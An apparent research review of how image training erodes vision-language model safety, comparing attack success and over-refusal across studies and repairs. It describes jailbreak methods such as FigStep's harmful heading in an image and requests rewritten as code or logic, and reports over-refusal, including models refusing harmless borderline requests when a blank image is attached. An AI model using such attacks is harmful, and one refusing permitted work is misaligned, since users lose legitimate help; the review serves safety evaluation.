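They used SorryBench and WildJailbreak for typed harmful requests. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. MM-SafetyBench, SIUO and FigStep pair a request with an image. In FigStep, the image shows a harmful heading above an empty numbered list, and the typed prompt asks the model to fill in the items. The harmless requests that sound dangerous came from XSTest.

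Testing safety this often adds little time to training. Training took about six hours on four graphics processors, and a safety evaluation took about a minute. The tests of visual ability took around 90 minutes, so a developer could run the safety tests at all 25 checkpoints and the visual tests at only a few.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose for about the first 300 steps and then shrank towards the end of the run. If harm levels off late in such a run, the smaller updates may be the reason, and further training at a higher rate could do more damage. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, also give a reason to test after each later stage. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B, which both answers questions about images and generates images. One round of training did no measurable damage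 to abilities it had not targeted. After three rounds in a row, the model had lost what it learned one round earlier and had become far worse at predicting ordinary text. They measured ability, but safety could follow the same pattern.

### What changed

| Test | Before image training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, attack success | 6.5 | 26.2 |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 10.9 | 58.1 |
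| Both text-only tests, attack success | 10.4 | 54.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench, attack success | – | 96.4 |
| SIUO, attack success | – | 96.0 |
| FigStep, attack success | – | 97.6 |
| All three image tests, attack success | – | 96.2 |
| XSTest, refusals of harmless requests | 68.0 | 19.6 |

The text-only average evidently pools all the prompts, so WildJailbreak gets nearly nine-tenths of the weight. If the two benchmarks counted equally, the increase in attack success would still be large, from 8.7% to 42.2%.

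The model's average score across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after, so its general ability had not collapsed. But none of those tests measures how well a model follows exact output instructions, where Choi and colleagues found the largest losses in other models.

Before multimodal training, LLaMA-2 Chat refused two-thirds of the harmless requests in XSTest, so it was overcautious and some of the change was an improvement. One SorryBench prompt asks for a light-hearted message teasing a roommate about his taste for adult films. The original model refused and the image-trained model wrote it, which some people would not consider a safety failure.

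LLaMA-2 Chat may still have been able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones after image training, and only become more willing to comply with both. One check is to take the share of harmful requests that did not produce a harmful answer and subtract the share of harmless requests that the model refused. A model that treats both kinds alike would score about zero. LLaMA-2 Chat scores 89.6 − 68.0 = 21.6 before image training and 45.6 − 19.6 = 26.0 after it, so by this measure it distinguished between them no worse than before. The measure is crude, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different benchmarks and a response can be harmless without being a refusal.

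### The other backbones in the appendix

Lee and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment with a second language model, Vicuna v1.5 7B. Its attack success on typed requests rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while its refusals on XSTest barely moved, from 27.3% to 25.3%. The same rough score fell from 61.1 to 16.0. A general increase in willingness cannot explain that, so the Vicuna result is better evidence of a real loss of safety than the LLaMA-2 result, even though the paper focuses mostly on LLaMA-2.

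All four results for the image-trained Vicuna are identical to those the researchers report elsewhere for the released LLaVA v1.5 7B, which has the same backbone and recipe, so the two rows probably describe one model. If that model is the public release, its training data may not have gone through the filter.

The appendix also covers three other open vision-language models: LLaVA-NeXT 8B, Phi-3-Vision and MiniCPM-V 2.6. Their attack success rates on typed requests ranged from 55.8% to 85.5%, so they were unsafe. But the researchers did not test the models' text-only originals, so we cannot tell from these results whether image training made them unsafe. The same comparison is missing for Tulu-2 7B, which the researchers used to study preference training.

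The before-and-after evidence therefore comes from two 7-billion-parameter language models from 2023. Lee and colleagues cite some outside support for it, an earlier study in which Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that vision-language models were easier to jailbreak than the language models they were built from.

### What filtering rules out

Filtering tests whether the loss of safety arose because the model learned to give harmful answers by imitating harmful examples. The loss occurred even after filtering, so it does not require examples that LLaMA-Guard recognises as harmful. The results include no LLaMA-2 run on the unfiltered data, so we don't know how much those examples would have added to the loss.

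The filter does not rule out other explanations. Nearly all the remaining examples are ordinary questions with helpful answers, and training on hundreds of thousands of them may teach a model to always answer. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) calls this "compliance bias". Its experiments suggest that when safety training works, it is mainly because the data contains refusals, and that harmful content in the examples matters less. However, the remedy it tests did little to improve safety on text-only requests.

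Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less even without images. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of text instructions, had this effect. The paper also finds that harmless audio data can weaken safety.

The missing control is a copy of LLaMA-2 Chat trained for the same number of steps on harmless text, like the one Choi and colleagues used to study instruction-following. Without it, the evidence does not fully support the claim that the loss comes from the adaptation process itself, because that process combines images with long training on answers that almost never refuse.

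This experiment also used LLaMA-Guard 3 both to filter the training data and to score the model's answers, so any kind of harm the classifier fails to recognise would stay in the data and go uncounted in the results. The remaining harmful examples could matter because training on one narrow kind of harm can affect answers on other subjects. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They then asked it unrelated questions about everyday photographs, and a judge model rated the worst of three answers to each question for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 1.4 to 70.7.

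Their training data was deliberately harmful, so it was much more harmful than a dataset in which a filter missed a few examples. Still, an auditor would do better to filter with one classifier, score with another, and have people read a sample of what each let through.

### Why the text and image results cannot be subtracted

The gap of nearly 42 points between the model's 96.2% on requests with images and its 54.4% on typed requests mixes the effect of the images with the effect of the questions, because the two sets of tests use different prompts. FigStep puts the harmful wording in the picture, and MM-SafetyBench can show a picture of a weapon and ask for steps to design "this product". The typed tests have their own difficulties, including jailbreaks.

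The image results may also be too high. LLaMA-Guard 3 8B reads only text, so it judged those answers without the pictures. In a FigStep example from Lee and colleagues, the heading was about ways to portray a race as inferior. The model wrote about stereotypes in general terms, warned that they perpetuate discrimination, and then described portraying the race as superior and as equal. Since the classifier counted 97.6% of the FigStep answers as harmful, it probably counted some as mild as this one.

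Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, kept the typed request the same and varied only the picture. Their main test set, VLSafe, contains 1,110 malicious requests, each with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer. LLaVA v1.5 7B gave unsafe responses to 61.5% of the requests with the original picture, 56.9% with a blank one and 1.9% with no picture. Because the requests were the same, the difference of about 60 points between the original picture and no picture is the effect of the image.

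Liu and colleagues ran the no-picture condition on the finished LLaVA model, whose backbone had already changed during multimodal training. They describe this condition as a test of the backbone, but it does not provide a comparison with the original Vicuna. In the equation that splits the total change in two, Liu and colleagues measured the image term and Lee and colleagues measured the text term. Adding their results would be a mistake because the two studies used different prompts and judge models.

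Results for LLaVA v1.5 7B, which appears in both studies, show the size of that problem. Its attack success rate on typed requests was 58.7% in one study and 1.9% in the other. On Liu and colleagues' second test set, which consists of jailbreak prompts, the rate was 12.7%. An auditor can learn very little about multimodal training from a vision-language model's attack success rate unless the text-only original has answered the same prompts.

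Liu and colleagues propose that an image pushes the backbone's internal activity away from the range in which its safety training works. To test this, they corrected the activity while the model was running:

h* = h(request, image) + [h(request) − h(request, meaningless image)]

Here h is the vector that a layer produces at the last position of the prompt. The bracket estimates the shift that comes from having any image at all, and the correction reverses it. With the bracket calculated separately for each request, the correction reduced the unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 68.0% to 66.1%.

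The correction does not change the model's weights, so LLaVA must have kept much of its ability to refuse these requests. Multimodal training is therefore unlikely to have erased the safety training. The main results do not include a test on harmless requests, which would show whether the correction restores LLaVA's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or just makes it refuse more often.

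### Auditing a repair

The same tests can show whether a safety repair works and what side effects it has. Lee and colleagues tried several repairs. For joint safety tuning, they mixed VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images, into the multimodal training data. For later safety tuning, they used VLGuard in a separate stage after multimodal training. For preference training, they trained the model to favour the better of two answers, using either text-only pairs or pairs with images. For weight merging, they averaged the weights of two finished models.

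| Model | Attack success, typed (%) | Attack success, with images (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Visual ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 after image training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Joint safety tuning | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Later safety tuning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Weight merging | 0.3 | 0.7 | not given | 61.6 |
| Tulu-2 after image training | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
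| Preference training, text-only pairs | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| Preference training, pairs with images | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

After joint tuning, the model was still about four times as likely as the original LLaMA-2 Chat to give a harmful answer to typed requests. An auditor who tested only with images would have missed this and judged the tuning a success. With images, attack success was close to zero on two of the benchmarks but 39.5% on SIUO, where the picture and the text are each harmless alone but dangerous together. Preference training on text-only pairs improved safety considerably on typed requests but little with images.

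Later safety tuning nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless requests. It also seems to have learned a stock refusal, since it rejected a text-only prompt about terrorist recruitment on the grounds that "the image is unsafe".

The model's scores on two of the three visual benchmarks fell by only 5.2 and 2.8 points, but its score on the third, MME, fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. MME questions have two possible answers, so a model that could not see the images would still score about 50% by guessing. This model is probably refusing to answer, or answering in a form that the scoring program cannot read. Liu and colleagues also tested a LLaVA model tuned on VLGuard after its multimodal training, and that model's science score fell by less than a point.

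To make the merged model, Lee and colleagues combined the later-tuned model with one that had received extra training in conversation about images:

merged weights = 0.4 × safety-tuned weights + 0.6 × conversation-tuned weights

The result looks like the best of the repairs, but they chose the 0.4 ratio by trying several on the same benchmarks they used to report the outcome. Their selection score averaged safety and visual ability but left out over-refusal, the problem that had spoiled later safety tuning. Their Vicuna experiment does include over-refusal, and the merged model refused 31.1% of harmless requests, a modest increase from 25.3% before the repair. However, its visual ability fell from 61.1% to 49.4%, so merging was a worse trade-off on this second backbone.

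The paper is also unclear about how the researchers counted refusals, since the main text describes a search for refusal phrases and the appendix describes prompting GPT-4. The choice matters when comparing repairs, because VLGuard-trained models often refuse in stock phrases that a search finds easily.

Over-refusal after safety tuning has persisted in newer models. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that VLGuard tuning lowered general performance by up to 17.1%, with the largest losses on questions with several images. Most of the failed answers they examined began with "I'm sorry". Safety tuning on text alone lowered performance by about 1%. They also gave models the same harmless instruction with a suitable picture, with a white picture and with no picture, and concluded that the tuning had made the models overcautious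 about images in particular. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Rong and colleagues that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21% of harmless requests before VLGuard tuning and 95% after it.

Even repairs with serious drawbacks don't always make a model much safer. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested VLGuard and two other repair datasets on everyday hazards and found only limited gains. The best dataset improved Qwen2.5-VL by about one percentage point.

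Better data can reduce the side effects of safety training. Ding and colleagues built a safety set that requires reasoning across several images, and training on it lowered attack success while raising average accuracy on five general tests by 0.83%. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) mixes ordinary tasks into safety training. This mixture raised the model's general score from 53.3 to 54.5. Leaving out the ordinary tasks lowered the score to 46.1 but kept most of the safety gain. An audit that measured only harm would have found little difference between the two versions.

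### What layer similarity can establish

Lee and colleagues also looked for where in the network safety was lost. They gave harmful questions to the original LLaMA-2 Chat and to checkpoints from steps 400, 5,200 and 10,000. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the original model's vector at the last position and each checkpoint's. It was close to 1 in the earliest layers and fell to around 0.2 in the deepest. In layers 6 to 14, which an earlier study had identified as important for refusing harmful requests, it was about 0.5. The similarity fell further as training went on.

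This shows where the two models process harmful questions differently and that the difference grew, but not that the difference caused the harm. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a change in layer 3 would alter the vectors in every later layer even if training had left those layers untouched. The vector at the last position also reflects the answer the model is about to give, so if one model is about to refuse and the other to comply, their vectors should differ whatever the reason. Harmless questions would have been a useful control, because a similar drop on those would mean the change wasn't specific to safety.

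The researchers used the same method to argue that safety tuning and image training change a model in different directions. Further training on conversations about images hardly changed the image-trained model's response to harmful questions, while safety tuning reduced the similarity to nearly 0.7 in the higher layers. But safety tuning is meant to change that response. The success of weight merging on LLaMA-2 suggests that one set of weights can achieve both goals.

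Freezing layers is a stronger test, because it changes the training and measures what happens to behaviour.

| Layers frozen during training | Visual ability (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Attack success, typed (%) | Attack success, with images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 25.1 | 58.6 | 97.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.1 | 21.3 | 65.3 | 98.4 |
| 6–14 | 65.2 | 27.4 | 41.3 | 91.5 |
| 15–31 | 48.3 | 26.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |

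The harm decreased only when layers 6 to 14 were frozen, and freezing them did not reduce visual ability. Freezing the 17 upper layers left far fewer weights to train but gave no protection, so the benefit doesn't come just from training less of the model. The middle layers do seem to matter, but even with them frozen, attacks using typed requests succeeded four times as often as they did on the original model, and freezing them helped little against attacks with images.

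The first row seems to describe the same fully trained model as the main results, but the rate for typed requests is 58.6% in this row and 54.4% in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference, so gaps of a few points between its models may not mean much.

### Whether newer models show the same loss

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare newer vision-language models before and after further training, but this is usually a later stage that teaches step-by-step reasoning. *SafeMLRM* (2025) compares five reasoning models with the four vision-language models they came from. Attack success was about 40 points higher in the reasoning models based on Qwen2.5. Across all the models, the final answers were less safe even when judged without the reasoning that preceded them. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that attack success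 on the HADES benchmark rose from 19.1% for Qwen2.5-VL to 69.1% for R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it.

These results show that newer backbones can still become less safe during further training. Both models in each comparison could already accept images, so the results don't show how first learning to do so affected safety.

Li and colleagues found that the finished 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL refused 97% of typed harmful requests. Without a result for Qwen3-8B on the same requests, we can't tell whether image training left safety intact or weakened it and later training restored it.

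An outsider could answer part of the question without training anything, by giving the same harmful and harmless typed requests to the 17 pairs of models that Choi and colleagues compared. This would measure the text term on backbones much newer than LLaMA-2.

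## Separating the effect of an attached image from the effect of the request

When a request comes with a picture, a vision-language model might refuse because of the typed words, because of what the picture shows, or because a picture is there at all. Two studies from 2026 separate these causes by changing one at a time. Li and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a clearly harmful request depends mostly on the words. Zhang and colleagues found that attaching a blank white image can make a model refuse many more harmless requests on sensitive subjects. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%.

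The two findings are compatible because the studies used different kinds of request. Both studies include Qwen3-VL-8B, whose results show how both findings can hold.

### Crossing the picture with the request

Li and colleagues' test set, VISAFE-EVAL, uses a crossed design that pairs each of eight image conditions with each of three kinds of typed request. The image conditions are no image, a blank image, the three styles of rendered text, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a picture of the harmful activity. The typed request states the harmful intention directly, asks an unrelated harmless question, or uses the neutral wording that asks for the steps of the activity shown.

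With this design, an auditor can change either the image or the request while holding the other fixed, and can also detect effects that depend on both. For example, a picture of a weapon might not affect the model's response to a harmful request, which it would refuse anyway, but might greatly change its response to a neutral one.

The ten models refused the following percentages of harmful and neutral requests:

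| Model | Harmful, no image | Harmful, blank image | Harmful, harmful picture | Harmful, rendered text | Neutral, harmful picture | Neutral, rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 88.1 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
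| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 81.8 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When the typed request was harmful, adding a harmful picture changed the refusal rate by at most 5 points in seven of the ten models. The largest change was in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose refusal rate fell by nearly 14 points. In about half of the cases where it stopped refusing, it referred to the picture before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often when any image was attached, even a blank one.

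The neutral request has no harmful words in the typed text. All ten models refused it more often when the picture contained the harmful request in writing than when it depicted a harmful scene. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the difference was 51 percentage points. When the typed question was harmless and the picture harmful, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Refusal therefore depends more on words, whether typed or written in the picture, than on what the picture depicts.

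The pictures still matter, since four models refused about 90% of the neutral requests when a picture was the only sign of harm. A lower rate isn't necessarily a failure, because a picture may convey much less of the harmful intention than a sentence does. For example, a viewer may reasonably assume that a person photographed at a workbench is doing something harmless.

The scoring also makes the neutral results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label each response as either a refusal or "substantive harmful content", so a harmless description of the picture fits neither label. The judge's prompt included the typed request and the response but not the picture. The published results for the neutral request leave out the blank image and the ordinary photograph, so we don't know how many responses would be labelled refusals when there was nothing to refuse.

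The choice of harmful intentions also limits the results. The researchers began with 1,873, cut them to 992 for quality, and kept the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. Most models therefore had little room to become stricter when an image was added. Selecting on the text-only results may exaggerate any fall in refusals, since some intentions may have qualified through refusals that the models would not repeat.

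Li and colleagues also examined the models' internals and found that refusals depend heavily on a small part of the backbone that responds to harmful text. They found no similarly small part that responds to harmful pictures.

### Adding a blank image to harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues compared responses with and without a blank image on three graded sets of 100 harmless requests each. The neutral set contains everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction-following. The borderline set comes from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that sound harmful but are not. The third set contains harmless requests from JailbreakBench on the same topics as its harmful ones.

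| Model | Neutral, refusals without → with blank image (%) | Borderline (%) | Topic-matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, the blank image did not change refusals of neutral requests but greatly increased refusals of borderline ones. The researchers describe this as a shift in the threshold for refusing. If a model refuses whenever a request seems risky enough, lowering the threshold slightly will affect requests already close to it but not everyday instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fits this description less well, because the blank image also led it to refuse 13 more neutral requests.

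The researchers later found that their borderline set covered only deception and harassment, because they had taken the first 100 prompts from the OR-Bench file, which is sorted by category. They repeated the test on three models with 30 prompts from each of the ten categories. Refusals rose by 52.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.3 for GPT-4o mini, slightly more than in the first test. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite they rose by 34.7 points, compared with 23 in the first test. Refusals rose in all 30 combinations of model and category, and 26 of the increases remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

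In the new sample, the effect also varied widely by subject. Adding the blank image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate by 80 percentage points on harmless prompts about deception, but by only 20 points on those about unethical conduct. The other two models' refusal rates rose most on different subjects. The control experiments seem to have used the original 100 prompts, so their results may not hold for all subjects.

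### Checking other explanations

Every prompt in the image condition had the same white image, so the image gave no information about which requests were harmful. A model might still have reason to be more careful if people attach images to risky requests more often than to safe ones, because an attachment would then be weak evidence of risk. Zhang and colleagues could not measure how often this happens. They reasoned that if the models were responding sensibly to the presence of an attachment, their behaviour should not depend on which meaningless image they received.

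The choice of image mattered a great deal for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 more of the 100 borderline prompts with a black square than with a white one of the same size. It refused 30 more with a picture of a caption about a mountain landscape than with a blank image of the same dimensions. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 28 more with the caption, while GPT-4o mini refused almost the same number with both images. An audit that used only one image would therefore give a poor estimate of how these models behave with others.

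Size was the important property for Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers ran on their own computers. White squares of 256, 512, 1,024 and 1,536 pixels a side raised its refusal rate by 23, 26, 31 and 36 points. Its refusal rate also rose with the size of grey and black squares.

Larger images take up more tokens, so the model might have been reacting to the longer input. To test this, the researchers padded the typed prompt with an irrelevant sentence, repeated until it added about as many tokens as each blank image. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the borderline prompts when nothing was added.

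| Tokens added | Refusals with padded text (%) | Refusals with blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47 | 73 |
| About 260 | 50 | 76 |
| About 2,310 | 54 | 86 |

The padding never raised refusals above the starting rate, so input length does not explain the effect in this model.

The model may instead have been reacting to being told about an image. The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B with and without a blank image, and with and without a system message (instructions the model receives before the user's request) that mentioned an image. The refusal rate was 51% with neither, 59% with the mention alone, 81% with the image alone and 79% with both. With the mention already present, adding the image produced 20 new refusals and removed none. The 8-point effect of the mention alone could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real effect of that size.

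Gemini 2.5 Flash did react to the mention of an attachment. With no image attached, it refused 14% of the borderline prompts. An instruction to respond to the text of the request raised this to 24%, and adding that any attached file was a meaningless placeholder raised it to 40%. Replacing "file" with "image" made no measurable difference. A tester who used a message like this to cancel the effect of an image would have made this model refuse more often because of the message itself.

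Telling the other three commercial models to ignore the image reduced the effect but did not remove it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase in refusals fell from 54 to 42 points.

Commercial services may also screen images with separate software, in which case the extra refusals would not come from the model. The researchers checked this by running Gemma 3 12B both through Amazon's hosting service and on their own computers. The blank image raised refusals from 6% to 13% on Amazon's service and from 5% to 12% on their own computers. This is good evidence that hosting made little difference to Gemma, but the effect was small in both cases. Qwen3-VL-8B provides stronger evidence that the model itself can produce the extra refusals, because its refusal rate rose by about 30 percentage points with no outside filter. Filters could still account for part of the effect in the commercial models.

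Finally, a judge model might mistake a more hesitant style for a refusal. Rescoring the ten-category responses with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave increases of 57.0, 34.0 and 34.7 points, close to the original results. Compared with human labels from a related experiment, the usual judge overcounted refusals by 3.8 points more in responses to images than in responses to text, with a 95% interval from −8.3 to 15.9. An error at the upper end of that interval could not produce a 50-point increase, though it could account for much of a 20-point one.

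### Models that showed no effect or the opposite one

Not all vision-language models show the effect. In a test of five open-weight models on the borderline prompts, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 51% to 83%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 37% and Pixtral 12B stayed at about 4%. InternVL3-8B rose by 7 points and Gemma 3 12B by 9, but neither increase was significant after correction.

Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B for most of their later experiments because it had the largest effect in this test. Choosing a model for this reason can overstate its effect, since the largest result is often partly luck. They therefore measured the effect again in two separate runs and found increases of 28 and 29 points.

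Attaching a blank image made most of the commercial models safer on OR-Bench's harmful prompts, which the benchmark's developers built by the same process as its harmless ones.

| Model | Attack success, no image (%) | Attack success, blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 13 |

By McNemar's test, the falls for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were significant and the other two were not. The extra caution therefore has a benefit, at least for some models. To compare it with the cost, the researchers calculate how much worse a harmful answer would have to be than an unnecessary refusal for the two to balance:

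k = [(1 − π) / π] × (extra refusals of harmless requests / harmful answers prevented)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful. In the second bracket, one quantity is a percentage of the harmful requests and the other is a percentage of the harmless ones. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives 10,000 borderline requests, 1% of them harmful. The blank image would cause it to refuse about 5,049 more of the 9,900 harmless requests and would prevent 18 harmful answers. The image would do more good than harm only if one harmful answer were at least 280 times as bad as one unnecessary refusal.

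Some people would accept that tradeoff for the most dangerous subjects. The calculation treats every harmless request as borderline, but most real requests are probably closer to the neutral set, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no increase. The increase across all its users would therefore be much smaller.

In two open-weight models, the blank image had the opposite effect, raising attack success from 48% to 81% for Pixtral 12B and from 37% to 76% for LLaVA v1.5 7B. In the LLaVA test, 39 prompts changed from a harmless response to a harmful one and none changed the other way. Liu and colleagues had also found that a blank picture made the same model much less safe. An auditor therefore can't assume that adding an image makes a model either stricter or more permissive.

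### How the two studies fit together

| Requests to Qwen3-VL-8B | Study | Measure | No image (%) | Blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, everyday | Li and colleagues | Refusals | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Harmless, everyday | Zhang and colleagues | Refusals | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless, borderline | Zhang and colleagues | Refusals | 53 | 82 |
| Harmful | Li and colleagues | Refusals | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Harmful | Zhang and colleagues | Attack success | 2 | 1 |

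The studies agree closely where they overlap. In both, a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on everyday requests by about 3 percentage points and hardly changed its response to harmful ones. The increase of nearly 30 points appeared only on borderline requests, which VISAFE-EVAL does not include.

The model already refused 97% of VISAFE-EVAL's harmful requests without an image, so adding one could raise its refusal rate by at most 3 points (a ceiling effect). An auditor who tested only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests would conclude that the blank image had almost no effect on this model, even though it could determine whether the model answers or refuses a legitimate question about self-harm or crime.

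Zhang and colleagues also tested the blank image on harmful requests that were more likely to succeed, using 100 requests from HarmBench in plain form and rewritten with published jailbreak methods. The image lowered attack success from 17% to 7% on the plain requests, from 52% to 40% on requests rewritten as set theory, and from 51% to 46% on those rewritten as formal logic, although the last fall could be chance. On requests rewritten as computer code, attack success rose from 63% to 73%, just short of statistical significance. The image can therefore make Qwen3-VL-8B safer when there is room for improvement, but the effect seems to depend on how the request is written.

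### Refusals for lack of visual evidence

A model sometimes declines to answer because the image doesn't contain the information requested, rather than because answering could cause harm. If someone asks what a person in a photograph had for breakfast, a good answer is that the photograph doesn't show it. An audit that counts this response as a safety refusal will overstate how often the model refuses for safety reasons.

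In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) classify refusals by the reason given. An evidence-based refusal points to something missing or mistaken, such as a detail the image doesn't show. A safety refusal describes the request as harmful or forbidden, and a generic refusal gives no clear reason. They tested three models on 900 harmless questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images.

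| Model | Attempted answers | Evidence-based refusals | Safety refusals | Generic refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 775 | 77 | 0 | 48 |
| InternVL3-8B | 661 | 168 | 0 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 588 | 220 | 0 | 92 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 34.7% of these harmless questions, but none of its refusals cited safety as the reason. An auditor who saw only the refusal rate might mistake it for overcaution. On questions like these, more refusals would usually be an improvement.

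The overall refusal rate can also stay almost the same while individual responses change. When Suresh and colleagues added an instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones normally, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but 21.8% of its responses moved to a different category. The model refused some questions it had previously answered, and answered slightly more that it had previously refused.

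Some responses both refuse and answer. A model may write that it can't tell a person's occupation from the picture and then guess that she is a doctor. These mixed responses were uncommon in the original models, but they made up as much as a third of one model's output after it was trained to refuse unanswerable questions. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" would count many of them as refusals. Suresh and colleagues therefore had their judge model give each response one main label and separately record whether it was mixed.

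The same problem may affect the over-refusal results in VISAFE-EVAL. Li and colleagues paired each image with an unrelated harmless question and found these refusal rates:

| Model | No image (%) | Blank image (%) | Ordinary photograph (%) | Harmful picture (%) | Rendered harmful text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.5 | 4.9 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1 | 15.3 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 59.9 |
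| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 5.3 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 4.9 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 32.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused almost as often with an ordinary photograph as with a harmful picture, and Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often with the ordinary one. Caution about harm probably doesn't explain most of these refusals. Many of the responses probably pointed out that the photograph was unrelated to the question, but the scoring recorded only whether the model refused, so we can't confirm this from the published rates.

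Zhang and colleagues also used a judge that did not record reasons, but their neutral prompts provide a partial check. If the models were refusing because a blank image shows nothing, they should have refused neutral requests too. Three of the four commercial models rarely did. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of neutral requests also rose, so the blank image's lack of content could explain some of its increase.

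A better audit would label the reason for each refusal and compare safety refusals separately, prompt by prompt. Suppose a model without an image refuses 10 times for safety and 30 times for lack of evidence, and with an image refuses 30 times for safety and 10 times for lack of evidence. The total is 40 in both cases, although the model is much more cautious about harm and much less careful about evidence when it has an image.

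### Why an image might move a model towards refusal

One possible explanation comes from D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average internal vector on requests it refuses and its average vector on requests it accepts:

d = average(refused) − average(accepted)

Strengthening this refusal direction while the model runs makes the model more likely to refuse. D'Incà and colleagues calculated the direction from text requests alone and tested it on images. In most layers of the three models they examined first, strengthening it made the models refuse to caption unsafe images more often than safe ones. A refusal direction learned from text therefore transfers at least partly to images.

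However, in Gemma 3 4B, safe and unsafe images both produced vectors that pointed towards refusal. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B also showed little separation between the two kinds of image. To correct for this, the researchers fed each model a set of images in random plain colours, averaged the resulting vectors, and subtracted that average from the vector for each new image. The vectors for unsafe images then pointed towards refusal, and those for safe images pointed away from it.

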